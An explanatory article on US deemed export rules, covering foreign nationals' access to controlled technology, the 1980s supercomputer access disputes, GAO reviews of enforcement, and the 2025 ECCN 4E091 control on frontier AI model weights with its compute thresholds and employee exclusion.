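# Deemed export rules and foreign nationals' access to controlled AI models and computing clusters

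## What is a deemed export, and who counts as a foreign national?

A deemed export is a transfer of controlled technical information inside the United States that US law treats as an export. Suppose an engineer in California goes through a controlled design file with a colleague, an Indian citizen on a temporary work visa. Under US law, their company has exported the file to India, and it needs a licence if it would have needed one to send the file there.

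The rule now affects AI companies. In January 2025 the US government put model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, under export control, but exempted most employees of the companies that hold them. In June 2026 it barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for 18 days, and in November 2026 it issued a rule on remote computing. These measures use older terms, many of which date from a 2016 rewrite of the definitions.

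### Licences, lists and end users

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. It acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and sets its rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export licence is BIS's permission for an export or other regulated activity. A licence exception is a standing permission in the EAR that a company can use without applying for a licence if it meets the conditions.

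The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part 734 of the EAR, defines what BIS regulates. As of April 2026, that was nearly everything in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is, with exclusions that include published information and the results of fundamental research. Items within this scope are "subject to the EAR", but it takes further steps to determine whether exporting them requires a licence.

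The company next looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, part 772 of the EAR, describes ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to propulsion and space vehicles (9), each with five groups lettered A to E. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that begins with the category and the group. The ECCN for AI model weights is 4E091, where 4 means computers and E means technology. An entry also gives reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and the company checks these against a chart of countries to see whether it needs a licence for its destination. Anything subject to the EAR but absent from the list is designated EAR99.

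The controls described so far depend on the item and its destination. Others depend on who will receive the item or what they will do with it, and these can require a licence where the list does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Deemed Export FAQs* gives two examples. In the first, a company wants to hire an Indian citizen who spent three years at an Indian organisation on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties. The company may hire this person, and needs a licence only if it will release listed technology that requires one for India. In the second, the Indian citizen is on sabbatical from such an organisation, and the company wants to discuss technology with him that needs no licence for India. The company must apply for a licence because he still works for the organisation and BIS counts what he learns as a transfer to his employer. BIS can also require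 a licence without publishing a rule, by sending an individual company an is-informed letter.

### What the rule covers

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology to a foreign person who is in the United States is an export, known as a deemed export. The same goes for source code, but not for object code. The section treats the export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) states that the release needs a licence only if exporting the same thing to that country would need one, so deemed exports are often legal without a licence.

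BIS states in its FAQs that a company may employ anyone with the right to work in the United States, and that the licence concerns what the company then shows that person. BIS reviews such releases because it considers working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor the most effective way to pass on sensitive know-how.

"Technology" here means information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. It includes the drawings for a machine and an engineer's spoken explanation of how to build it, but not the machine itself. Blueprints, formulae, manuals and conversations can all contain technology, and a visitor can also acquire it by looking.

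Many entries on the control list cover only technology "required" for a controlled product. BIS illustrates the term with a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Production methods A, B and C together allow a manufacturer to reach only 399 MHz, but adding methods D and E brings the product to 400. Only D and E are "required" technology, because only they are peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled speed. They stay controlled even if the manufacturer later uses them to make a slower product. An expert may therefore be able to share most of their knowledge of a controlled product freely, provided someone has separated the "required" technology from the rest.

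The EAR defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, all six together. Where an entry controls "use" technology, teaching a foreign colleague only to operate the equipment does not release that technology. The Commerce Department's Inspector General wanted to change "and" to "or", so that operating instructions alone would count. BIS declined in a 2006 Federal Register notice, *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements*, after universities objected that the change would cover routine laboratory work. Some companies told BIS that they already read the word as "or", to be safe. If an entry names one of the activities separately, such as installation, technology for that activity is controlled on its own.

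Source code is a program as programmers write it, and object code is the compiled version that a machine can execute. BIS applies its deemed export rules to source code, as it does to technology, but not to object code. The likely reason is that a person can learn how a program works by reading its source code, whereas object code is mainly useful for running it. A company can therefore give a foreign employee in the United States a compiled program without making a deemed export. Sending the same program abroad is still an ordinary export and may need a licence.

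Encryption software has its own definition of export, in § 734.17, which covers sending the software out of the United States or transferring it within the country to a foreign embassy or affiliate. Showing encryption source code to a foreign colleague in the United States falls outside this definition.

### When a release happens

A release triggers the rule. Under § 734.15, a release is either a visual or other inspection that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of that material.

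The word "reveals" is important and fairly new. Before 2016, BIS referred to foreign nationals' visual inspection of US equipment and facilities, which made it sound as though a factory tour might itself be an export. The old text, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR § 734.2* (2014), also treated the use abroad of personal knowledge acquired in the United States as a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) replaced the inspection wording and brought the EAR's terms closer to those of the arms-export regulations. It also dropped the clause on personal knowledge because inspection and exchange already covered it.

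In the same document, BIS concluded that seeing an item briefly is "not necessarily sufficient" to release the technology for making it, since a person can look at a machine without learning how to build one. Having "theoretical or potential access" to technology is also not a release, because unused access reveals nothing. If an engineer's account can open a folder of controlled files but the engineer never opens it, no deemed export has occurred.

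Both points are narrower than they may first appear. BIS wrote "not necessarily", and the test is what the person learns, regardless of how long they look. Someone may learn nothing by walking past a chip-making machine but could learn a whole one-page formula in a few seconds. The passage about potential access also appears in BIS's explanation of the rule, not in the regulation, where the only relevant word is "reveals". Three commenters asked BIS to add "actually" to the text, but BIS refused, saying its intent was already clear. A company that relies on the distinction is therefore relying on BIS's explanation, which is good evidence of how the agency reads the rule but is not part of it.

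One commenter found the phrase "or otherwise transferring" confusing, but BIS kept it, explaining that releases are a subset of transfers. Elsewhere, the EAR defines a transfer as a shipment, transmission or release. Together, these definitions suggest that if a foreign colleague never opens a controlled file, emailing it to them may still count as a deemed export, but leaving it on a shared drive does not. BIS did not address that case in the 2016 document.

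The EAR has separate provisions for passwords and decryption keys. Under § 734.15(b), anyone who uses a password to release technology, to themselves or to someone else, needs the same authorisation as for exporting it to the recipient. BIS wanted to hold the hacker who breaks into a database responsible, rather than the company that filled it. The provision applies even if the person did not know that the file was controlled. Under § 734.19, a person who hands over a password also needs authorisation, but only if they know that an unauthorised release will result. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from wilful avoidance of the facts, so an administrator cannot avoid responsibility by declining to ask who will use the password.

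Moving or storing an unclassified file is not an export if only the sender and the intended recipient have the means to decrypt it and the encryption meets a stated federal standard or an equally effective one. The main exception is deliberate storage in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). Having access to a file in encrypted form is not a release.

### Who counts, and as a national of where

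The EAR defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a "protected individual" under immigration law, a group that includes refugees and people with asylum. "Foreign national" means the same thing in the EAR. Visitors and workers outside these groups are covered whatever their visa or length of stay, and BIS's FAQs mention tourists, students, scholars, airline crew and diplomats. The term also covers foreign companies, governments and international organisations.

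The EAR also use the term "US person", which can overlap with "foreign person". For several rules on end uses, "US person" includes anyone physically in the United States. An Indian engineer in San Francisco on an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, is therefore a foreign person when a colleague shows her a controlled file, but a US person under the rules on helping with a foreign missile programme.

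Once a company knows that someone is a foreign person, it has to determine which country applies. The EAR uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, not their place of birth. The Inspector General had recommended using country of birth, but BIS rejected that in the 2006 Federal Register notice because people declare an affiliation by choosing a citizenship or permanent home, not by being born somewhere. Almost all the public comments had opposed the change, and many complained that the Inspector General had offered no evidence for it. Ten years later BIS wrote its existing policy into § 734.13.

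The test can assign a person to a country with looser export controls or to one with stricter controls. On the wording of § 734.13, a lifelong British citizen who took permanent residency in China last year would count as Chinese. Employers applying the test also need to know what "permanent residency" means in every country's immigration system. Four commenters raised deemed export issues of this kind in 2016, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed that they had merit but deferred them as too complex for that year's rule. When someone's status is unclear, BIS tells companies to ask it for a determination, which it bases on where the person has stronger family, professional, financial and employment ties.

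The State Department applies a stricter test under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the technical data behind them. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, releasing such data to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Universities can be subject to both regimes, so Boston College's *Key Definitions* sets the two tests side by side.

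### Releases outside the United States

The same idea applies abroad. Under § 734.14, releasing controlled technology or source code in one foreign country to a national of another is a deemed reexport to that person's country. In the basic case on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* page, a US exporter sends technology to a firm in country A that employs someone from country B who needs it for the job. The firm must get any licence that a transfer to country B would require. The most-recent-nationality test applies here too, so a Chinese citizen with British permanent residency who receives the technology in London counts as British, and no deemed reexport takes place.

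For deemed reexports, though, § 734.20 contains exclusions that don't exist for releases by a US company to its staff in the United States. They apply only if the foreign firm itself may lawfully hold the technology. A release is not a deemed reexport if the technology could have been sent to the employee's country without a licence. A release is also excluded if it takes place in a Country Group A:5 country (a group that BIS describes as close military allies) or the United States, and the person is a permanent and regular employee whose only nationality is that of an A:5 country. "Permanent and regular" means employed for at least a year, or on a long-term contract under which the person works full time and exclusively for the firm, at its direction and under a nondisclosure agreement.

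Permanent and regular employees from other countries can also qualify, under stricter conditions. The firm needs effective procedures against diversion and one of several further safeguards. For example, the employee might hold a security clearance from the host government, or the firm might have a nondisclosure agreement and screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, such as regular travel there, business relationships or a salary from there. BIS states in this provision that nationality does not by itself bar access.

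Under § 734.20, a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a British company may, after screening, read a controlled file in London without their own licence. If the same person, with no other residency and the same clean screening, took a job with a US company in San Francisco, § 734.20 would not apply, because it excludes releases only from the definition of a deemed reexport.

### One file, four employees

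Suppose a company in the United States gives the same controlled file to four of its staff. The file's ECCN requires a licence for China, India and Iran but not for Canada or the United Kingdom, and no licence exception applies. Real entries differ, so whether a licence is needed always depends on the particular ECCN, but the way to determine which country applies to each person is the same for all of them.

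| Employee | Foreign person? | Country under the EAR | Licence for this file? | Countries if the ITAR governed the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | No | None | No | None |
| Indian citizen on an H-1B visa | Yes | India | Yes | India |
| Iranian-born Canadian citizen | Yes | Canada | No | Canada, and Iran if ever an Iranian citizen |
| Chinese citizen who later gained British permanent residency | Yes | United Kingdom | No | China and the United Kingdom |

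The rule does not apply to green card holders, including those who are Chinese citizens. The company has to apply to BIS for approval for the Indian engineer, and each application can name only one person. BIS's stated policy is to approve if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. The approval lasts only as long as the engineer's visa and work permission, and the company no longer needs it once she gets a green card.

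The Canadian's case matches one in older guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which treated a Chinese citizen who had since become Canadian as Canadian. Birth in Iran does not affect which country's entry the company looks up. If the company applies for a licence, however, the 2024 guidelines call for the person's place of birth and every citizenship and permanent residency they hold, and BIS weighs that background when it judges the risk of diversion.

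These answers depend on how the file is classified. If its ECCN required a licence for every country, the company would need one for the Indian, the Canadian and the British resident, but not for the green-card holder. If the file were EAR99, list-based controls would not require a licence for any of them. An end-user control could still apply. If the British resident were on leave from a Chinese institute on the Entity List, then under BIS's reasoning in the sabbatical case, the release would be a transfer to the institute, regardless of their residency papers.

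The British resident's status is also the least stable of the four. BIS counts this employee as British only while they keep their residency, which they may lose after moving to California. If they lose it, BIS counts them as Chinese again, and the next release of the same kind of file needs a licence.

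## Where did the rule come from, and how has it worked in practice?

The United States built its system of commercial export controls after the Second World War and tightened it during the Cold War to prevent foreign theft of US technology (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The Export Administration Act of 1979, a predecessor of ECRA, already counted some transfers inside the country as exports. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes two kinds: transfers to an affiliate of a controlled country, and transfers to someone who knew or intended that the technology would go on to an unauthorised party. Neither kind depended on the recipient's nationality alone.

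In the early 1980s officials began to single out foreign nationals anyway. In autumn 1981 the State Department cited the export regulations when it asked Harvard and several other universities to monitor visiting Chinese students. Harvard refused, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985). The Defense Department later asked some scientific conferences to bar non-citizens, and 12 scientific associations pledged to withhold papers from presentation rather than screen their audiences.

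In 1982, a National Research Council panel wanted basic research to stay open but accepted some controls in "gray areas" between basic research and classified work, according to *Making waves* (Physics Today, January 1987). It preferred that the government write these controls into research contracts instead of using export regulations. Three years after the panel, the National Science Foundation (NSF) tried a contract clause, and the universities rejected it.

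### The dispute over university supercomputers

In 1985 the NSF was putting $200 million into national supercomputer centres at four universities. It knew that the White House, the Pentagon and other agencies were working on a policy for foreign users, so it wrote its own restriction into the draft agreements, barring citizens of Warsaw Pact countries and China from the machines. University officials refused to sign, as Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* reported that September. They objected that the centres would do no classified work and that the foreign scholars were in the country legitimately. They also complained that private firms were leasing time on similar machines to anyone who could pay.

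The NSF backed down and replaced the ban with a promise that each centre would follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted. The San Diego centre accepted this, as did the one run by a consortium that included Princeton, which reserved the right to withdraw if the policy infringed academic freedom. Illinois and Cornell objected even to the new wording, and the NSF dropped it for them.

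The Pentagon was less willing to yield. In July it said it would try to keep Soviet-bloc students and scholars from using virtually all the supercomputers in the United States (Sanger, 1985, *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers*). The president of the Association of American Universities told Sanger that he could not recall a similar curb on scientific exchange (1985, *Curb on Campus Computers*).

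Part of the pressure came from an arrangement with Japan that officials were treating as classified. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified minutes and policy papers, describes the arrangement. Japan was the only other country that made supercomputers, and it had agreed to sell them abroad only if nationals of "proscribed" countries got no access. The proscribed countries were the mainly communist ones that CoCom, the Western allies' export-control committee, had placed under embargo. By August 1985 Japan had turned down three dozen visa applications on this basis. The United States had no equivalent rule, and its negotiators had told Japan they planned to act soon.

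The papers give three aims for the controls on supercomputers. The government wanted to stop proscribed countries from acquiring the machines, to keep those countries' nationals away from the technology for building them, and to stop those nationals from using Western machines to learn about the technology or to do military work that a less powerful computer could not handle. The last aim goes beyond what the deemed export rule now covers, because a visitor who runs a weapons calculation on a supercomputer may gain a great deal without learning how to build the machine.

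An interagency committee met on 12 August to choose a policy. Most agencies favoured a strict ban on proscribed nationals for computers that the government owned and operated, though the Energy Department and the White House science office wanted a security briefing before they agreed. For university and private machines, the committee had three options:

- no access at all, with the visa process as the means of enforcement;
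- no access, with exceptions that the government would grant case by case;
- indirect access, in which the managers of each centre would screen and monitor the work.

The committee decided to consult universities before choosing, and to present a complete ban as its starting position. According to the options paper, a ban would stop some harmless science and might not be fully effective. The paper's objection to indirect access was partly diplomatic, since the US government could hardly insist on a full ban in its sales abroad while letting the same people use machines in the United States.

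The NSF argued that ordinary management of the centres would be enough. Its director, Erich Bloch, listed the safeguards in a letter of 27 September, which Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* described in December 1985. Staff would watch the locked machine rooms around the clock, and the computer contractors would hold the maintenance manuals. Most computing time would go to peer-reviewed projects, the centres would record each user's time to the millisecond, and intelligence agencies could see the list of users. Bloch acknowledged that misuse by authorized users was the larger worry, but he expected colleagues to notice anyone who used more time than their results justified.

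Another NSF official, John Connolly, ran the names of 700 principal investigators through State Department computers and found two, both Czech citizens, whom the policy might exclude. His check is useful evidence that few project leaders came from the Soviet bloc, but it provides little information about the students and visitors who worked under them. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official who argued hardest for a ban, was more concerned with who the visitors were than with how many came, and said they were often suspected or known intelligence agents. He also doubted that the government could administer exceptions meaningfully. The American Physical Society called limits on unclassified university facilities an unprecedented intrusion into academic freedom.

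The universities had won the dispute over the contracts, but the broader question was still open in January 1987. President Reagan had issued a directive exempting unclassified fundamental research from most controls, another interagency panel was studying access to supercomputers, and the NSF was arguing that it no longer controlled the machines because it had transferred ownership.

### The 1994 rule and its licences

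In 1994 the Commerce Department adopted the deemed export rule in roughly its present form. The rule's application depended on the recipient's nationality, regardless of what either party knew or intended about where the technical data would go next.

GAO found that in fiscal year 2001 Commerce approved 822 deemed export licence applications and rejected 3. Deemed export licences made up almost a tenth of all the export licences it approved and were generally valid for two years. China accounted for 73 percent of the deemed export licences, followed by Russia with 77 licences. About 90 percent of the deemed export licences were for electronics, computers, or telecommunications and information security. The most common combination by far was a Chinese citizen working with electronics, which includes semiconductor technology.

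The rejection rate of less than half a percent understates the system's effect, because it leaves out applications that Commerce returned without a decision and people for whom employers never applied. Commerce also attached security conditions to almost every licence. An interagency group had drawn up standard conditions in 1997, and one of them barred the foreign employee from "unmonitored use of high-performance computers". Others kept the employee away from technical data on advanced microprocessors and from the design of computers above a set performance limit. The government could thus restrict the use of powerful computers by nationality, but only for people who already needed a licence to see controlled technology. Defense Department officials told GAO that without the conditions they would have recommended rejecting many of the applications.

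GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) gives a longer data series. For 13 "countries of concern", which the public version does not name, it compares the number of nationals under deemed export licences with the number approved for H-1B visas in high-technology fields.

| Fiscal year | People covered by deemed export licences | H-1B approvals in high-technology fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 655 | 165,804 |
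| 2005 | 375 | 156,969 |
| 2006 | 452 | 185,243 |
| 2007 | 556 | 204,095 |
| 2008 | 572 | 193,821 |
| 2009 | 568 | 142,758 |
| Total | 3,178 | about 1.05 million |

These figures count people, and a licence could then name several, so they cannot be compared with the 822 licences of 2001. The technologies were much the same. Computers accounted for 32 percent over the six years, telecommunications and information security for 26 percent, and electronics for 25 percent. The figures end long before the government controlled AI model weights, so they show how the system treated chip and computer engineers, but not how much demand AI companies might create.

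GAO treated the gap between visas and licences as a possible sign of risk. Commerce replied that the ratio of licences to visas, 0.3 percent, was about right because roughly the same share of ordinary exports needed a licence. GAO pointed out that Commerce had given no reason why the two shares should match, and none is obvious. Still, the gap is weak evidence of violations, because GAO did not know how many of the jobs involved controlled technology.

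The total can be misleading because the figures vary widely between countries. One country had about 818,000 of the visa approvals but only 444 people under licence (roughly one in 1,800), while another had about 149,000 approvals and 2,184 people under licence (one in 70). These are probably India and China, judging by the 2001 record and the usual pattern of H-1B visas. At least part of the difference was lawful. In 2002 a licence exception already let Indian, Pakistani and Israeli nationals see technology controlled only for national security reasons, and people covered by an exception do not appear in the licensing data.

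### What the reviewers found

In a 2002 report, GAO found that Commerce had little way of knowing whether firms applied for deemed export licences when they should, or whether they then kept to the conditions. GAO had analysed a year of licensing records, interviewed agents at all eight of Commerce's enforcement field offices and spoken to 11 firms that held these licences.

Commerce's analysts screened about 54,000 visa applications from overseas in 2001 to find firms that had failed to apply for deemed export licenses. They sent 160 possible cases to the field offices, but headquarters could not say what had become of those cases. The analysts did not look at foreign nationals who were already in the country and changed their status to H-1B, often after graduating from a US university. GAO counted at least 15,000 such people from countries of concern who held science and technology jobs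 that year.

Monitoring of licence conditions was worse. Commerce checked whether firms had submitted their security plans but rarely visited to see whether they followed them. Officials called this work a low priority and said the system relied on firms' honesty. They also said their staff could not tell whether a chip's features were smaller than a licence allowed, or verify what a foreign employee had discussed with colleagues. Commerce disputed GAO's conclusion that its monitoring was ineffective, but agreed that it could not fully monitor all the conditions and needed more realistic ones. The Defense Department was therefore relying on conditions that Commerce rarely checked when it agreed to licences.

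Two years later, the Offices of Inspector General, the internal watchdogs of several departments, jointly reviewed releases to foreign nationals. According to NAFSA, an association for international education, the Commerce Inspector General published its own report, *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology*, in March 2004. The report criticised Commerce for directing its outreach at organisations that already applied for licences. It also proposed judging people by country of birth and counting operating instructions alone as "use" technology, but Commerce later rejected both proposals.

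The Inspector General had a reasonable argument on the second proposal. People who train a foreign colleague to operate a machine often pass on controlled information, and senior licensing officials at Commerce disagreed about what "use" meant. According to GAO, Commerce held that its definition let foreign researchers run controlled equipment but not reverse-engineer it.

Commerce's explanation of the existing text does not seem to have resolved the inconsistency, although Commerce announced that it had when it dropped the proposed change in May 2006. On Commerce's guidance, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, applied for 37 deemed export licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications and then told NIH that it need not apply for such licences, although the definition had not changed. This shows that the agency in charge of the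 rule could misapply it. The 17 months cover the whole batch, so the wait for a typical licence can't be worked out from them.

Commerce also sought advice from an outside panel, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which reported in December 2007. The committee accepted that the controls could significantly strengthen national security by keeping advanced civilian technology from foreign militaries and terrorists. It also found that they placed burdens on US companies and universities that overseas competitors did not face, at a time when 65 percent of US manufacturers reported shortages of qualified staff, particularly scientists and engineers. It concluded that the government should replace the system. The government has since revised the definitions but kept the basic rule.

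GAO reviewed the subject again in 2011, mostly to see what had come of the earlier recommendations. It compared licensing and visa records and met 33 companies, universities and other organisations. Commerce had started a programme to monitor licence conditions in 2006 but dropped it after 2007, citing its budget and competing priorities. It had planned to contact about 300 companies and universities about the rule but reached roughly 11 percent. It screened 54,000 overseas visa applications in 2001 and 150 in 2009, and the 2009 screening produced one referral. Commerce said that following up leads and intelligence resulted in better investigations, but gave GAO no documents to support this.

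### Penalties and undetected releases

From 2004 to 2009, Commerce fined 14 US companies a total of about $2.3 million for unauthorised releases to nationals of 25 countries. The largest fine in a deemed export case was $560,000, for releasing technical data to a foreign national. In the criminal cases, one company and two individuals released listed technology to nationals of the same country without a licence. They were fined $517,000 and lost their export privileges for 20 years. GAO did not name any of the offenders.

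The average fine for the 14 companies was about $164,000, which a large chip or computing firm could easily pay. Losing export privileges is a much heavier penalty for a firm that sells abroad, but Commerce imposed it on only one company in those six years.

Sixteen investigations ended in penalties over the period. This is a minimum count of violations, and it depends heavily on how hard the government looked. Commerce officials told GAO that employers have their own reasons to guard valuable technology, and many surely do. But the department's enforcement staff said that many small and medium-sized employers had no mechanism for protecting such technology, and most of the organisations GAO met thought that many firms of that size had never heard of the rule. Companies that don't know they need a licence won't apply for one or report themselves for lacking one.

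A release may be a conversation or a look at a drawing, so nothing crosses a border and there is no shipping record for an investigator to find. Counterintelligence officials could not make up for the missing records either. Their director testified in 2005 that the government had limited insight into foreign intelligence operations in the United States. GAO's *Export Controls* report on universities, from December 2006, cites a government intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive US technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable cost". That assessment covered foreign access in general, so even a precise figure would not have shown how much of the loss came from releases that lacked a required licence.

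## Are model weights controlled technology?

Most deemed export licences in the 2000s covered technical information that an engineer could read or hear about and then use. Model weights are harder to classify. A weights file is a long list of numbers, and nobody can learn how to build a model by reading it. But anyone who has the file and the model's architecture can run the model on their own computers, outside the developer's control.

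From January 2025 until November 2026, the EAR listed the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights) under ECCN 4E091. BIS removed the entry without ever enforcing it. The entry still matters as a detailed record of which weights BIS thought it should control and whose access it was willing to restrict.

### Technology, software or neither

If model weights are technology, a US company may need a licence to share them with a foreign national working in the United States. If they are closer to object code, it would need a licence only to send them abroad.

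The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the entry for model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The notice describes AI models as software programs but puts their weights in group E, the technology group. It explains that a model's architecture sets out a series of mathematical operations, and that training adjusts the weights, the numbers that give some operations more influence than others. Without the trained weights, the program's outputs are meaningless.

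That description supports treating weights as technology. The EAR defines technology as information necessary for, among other things, developing or operating an item. Weights are information, and nobody can usefully operate the model without them. They also help with development, because anyone who has them can train the model further. BIS noted that access to the weights makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

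There are also good arguments against treating model weights as technology. People learn things from drawings and manuals, and the deemed export rule assumes that technology can be learned from in this way, because an inspection is a release only if it "reveals" technology. An engineer who scrolls through a weights file learns almost nothing, so in this respect weights resemble object code. It is also unclear which item the weights are information about. A blueprint is separate from the machine it describes, but the weights are most of what makes a model valuable, so it is somewhat odd to call them information for operating the model.

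Weights do not fit the definition of "software" well either. The EAR defines software as programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions for a computer. Weights are numbers that a program reads and does arithmetic with, not instructions. On the definitions alone, the case for technology seems slightly stronger. That case is weaker given the purpose of the deemed export rule, which is to stop people from taking know-how to another country. BIS did not need to settle the argument, because it writes the control list as well as the definitions. By naming weights in a technology entry, it made them technology for the purposes of that entry but left the question open for all other weights.

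Even for the weights that BIS listed, it is not always clear what would count as a release. Sending a colleague the file is easy to treat as a written exchange. BIS said that the rule placed no new restrictions on access through applications or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers query a model without receiving its weights. A foreign engineer who runs the model inside the company's systems but never opens or copies the file falls between these cases.

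### Why BIS chose weights over code

BIS focused on weights partly because they are expensive to produce. Training takes vast amounts of data and thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. Architectures and supporting code are often public, and where they are not, reverse-engineering them may be much easier than training new weights. An adversary with the code but not the weights would have to train its own, and US chip controls are meant to keep it from getting the chips to do so.

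BIS also worried that nobody can recall a copied file. A thief can send it anywhere instantly, and BIS thought further spread would be difficult to prevent after even one diversion.

The argument about cost is strongest when the adversary lacks chips. An adversary with enough chips has less need for a particular set of weights and may gain more from unpublished methods for training its own models efficiently.

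### How ECCN 4E091 worked

The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Parameters were any values the model learned in training. The operations counted were the mathematical steps of the initial training and all later training, including fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and curate data.

BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for capability because models trained with more computation tend to perform better, and it said it would consider better measures if they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier.

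A developer can estimate the number of training operations from the size of the model and the amount of data. BIS gives the example of a single layer that connects each of I inputs to each of O outputs, so it has N = I × O weights. Running one piece of training data through the layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working backwards to adjust the weights takes another 4N. The total is 6N for each piece of data, or 6ND for a dataset of D pieces. Developers use the same formula as a rough estimate for whole language models, where D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words).

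If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other AI model, the developer had to include the operations spent generating that data in the count. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to include the operations spent training it too. Without this provision, a company could have trained a very large model and then used its outputs to train a strong but smaller one that stayed below the threshold.

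Published weights were exempt, however much computation was used to train them. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and judged that for now the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks.

The entry also had a minimum compute threshold that rose with the best open model. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. It therefore exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. This threshold assumed the most efficient published training methods, so it could be well below the number of operations used to train the open model itself. Better methods would normally lower the threshold over time, but BIS stated that it should not fall, so that companies could rely on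 the exemption.

F is hard for a company to work out because it describes a hypothetical training run. A company could classify its own model by relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask BIS for a classification.

A weakness of the test was that it compared computation rather than capability. A company with unusually efficient secret methods might use fewer than F operations to train a model better than any open one. The entry would not have covered that model, although BIS's explanation describes the exemption as one for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one.

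The entry had a separate threshold for models built on open ones. When a company trained published weights further and kept the result private, the entry applied only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of F, whichever was higher. The percentage is higher once F passes 10^26. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry uses 2.5 × 10^25.

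Suppose F is 2 × 10^26. The allowance for additional training is then a quarter of F, or 5 × 10^25. The developer of the best open model was less efficient than it could have been and used 2.4 × 10^26 operations. Another company trains a closed model with 500 billion weights on 60 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

| Model | Operations counted | Covered by 4E091? |
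|---|---|---|
| The closed model | 1.8 × 10^26 | No, because the count is below F |
| The closed model after 4 × 10^25 operations of further training | 2.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The closed model, if 15 percent of its training had used unpublished text from an older private model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and run | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The open model after 4 × 10^25 operations of private training | 2.8 × 10^26 | No, because the additional training is within the allowance |
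| The open model after 5.5 × 10^25 operations of private training | 2.95 × 10^26 | Yes |

The last model would have been exempt if BIS had based the 25% allowance on the operations that the open model's developer actually used, which would have made it 6 × 10^25 operations. The first model's status depends on how good the best open model is. If F were only 1.5 × 10^26, the entry would have covered the closed model from the start until someone published a stronger open model.

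### Where a licence was needed

ECCN 4E091 required a licence for every destination, so a company could not avoid the requirement by showing that a colleague was British rather than Chinese.

The rule favoured companies from the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. If the end user or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters anywhere else, BIS would review the licence application under a presumption of denial. A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let organisations based in the listed countries receive weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5, as long as they stored the files in a facility that met BIS's security standards.

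Those standards also required data centres to screen people by their employment history, not their citizenship. A data centre had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country. People who had worked for companies headquartered in those countries needed additional vetting. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the regulation as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

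BIS also applied 4E091 to weights that foreign companies produced abroad with chips subject to the EAR. If a French company had trained such a model, giving the weights to an Indian citizen in Paris could have been a deemed reexport to India. BIS warned US cloud companies that training a covered model for the US subsidiary of a company based outside the listed countries carried a substantial risk that the customer would export the weights without a licence. It told them to ask about the customer's plans.

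### The exclusion for employees

Under section 742.6(a)(13), reproduced in AGORA, the worldwide licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports for "permanent regular employees" of organisations headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners. Subsidiaries qualified if their ultimate parent was headquartered there. Without this exemption, every US lab above the threshold would have needed a licence for each researcher on a temporary visa who received the weights.

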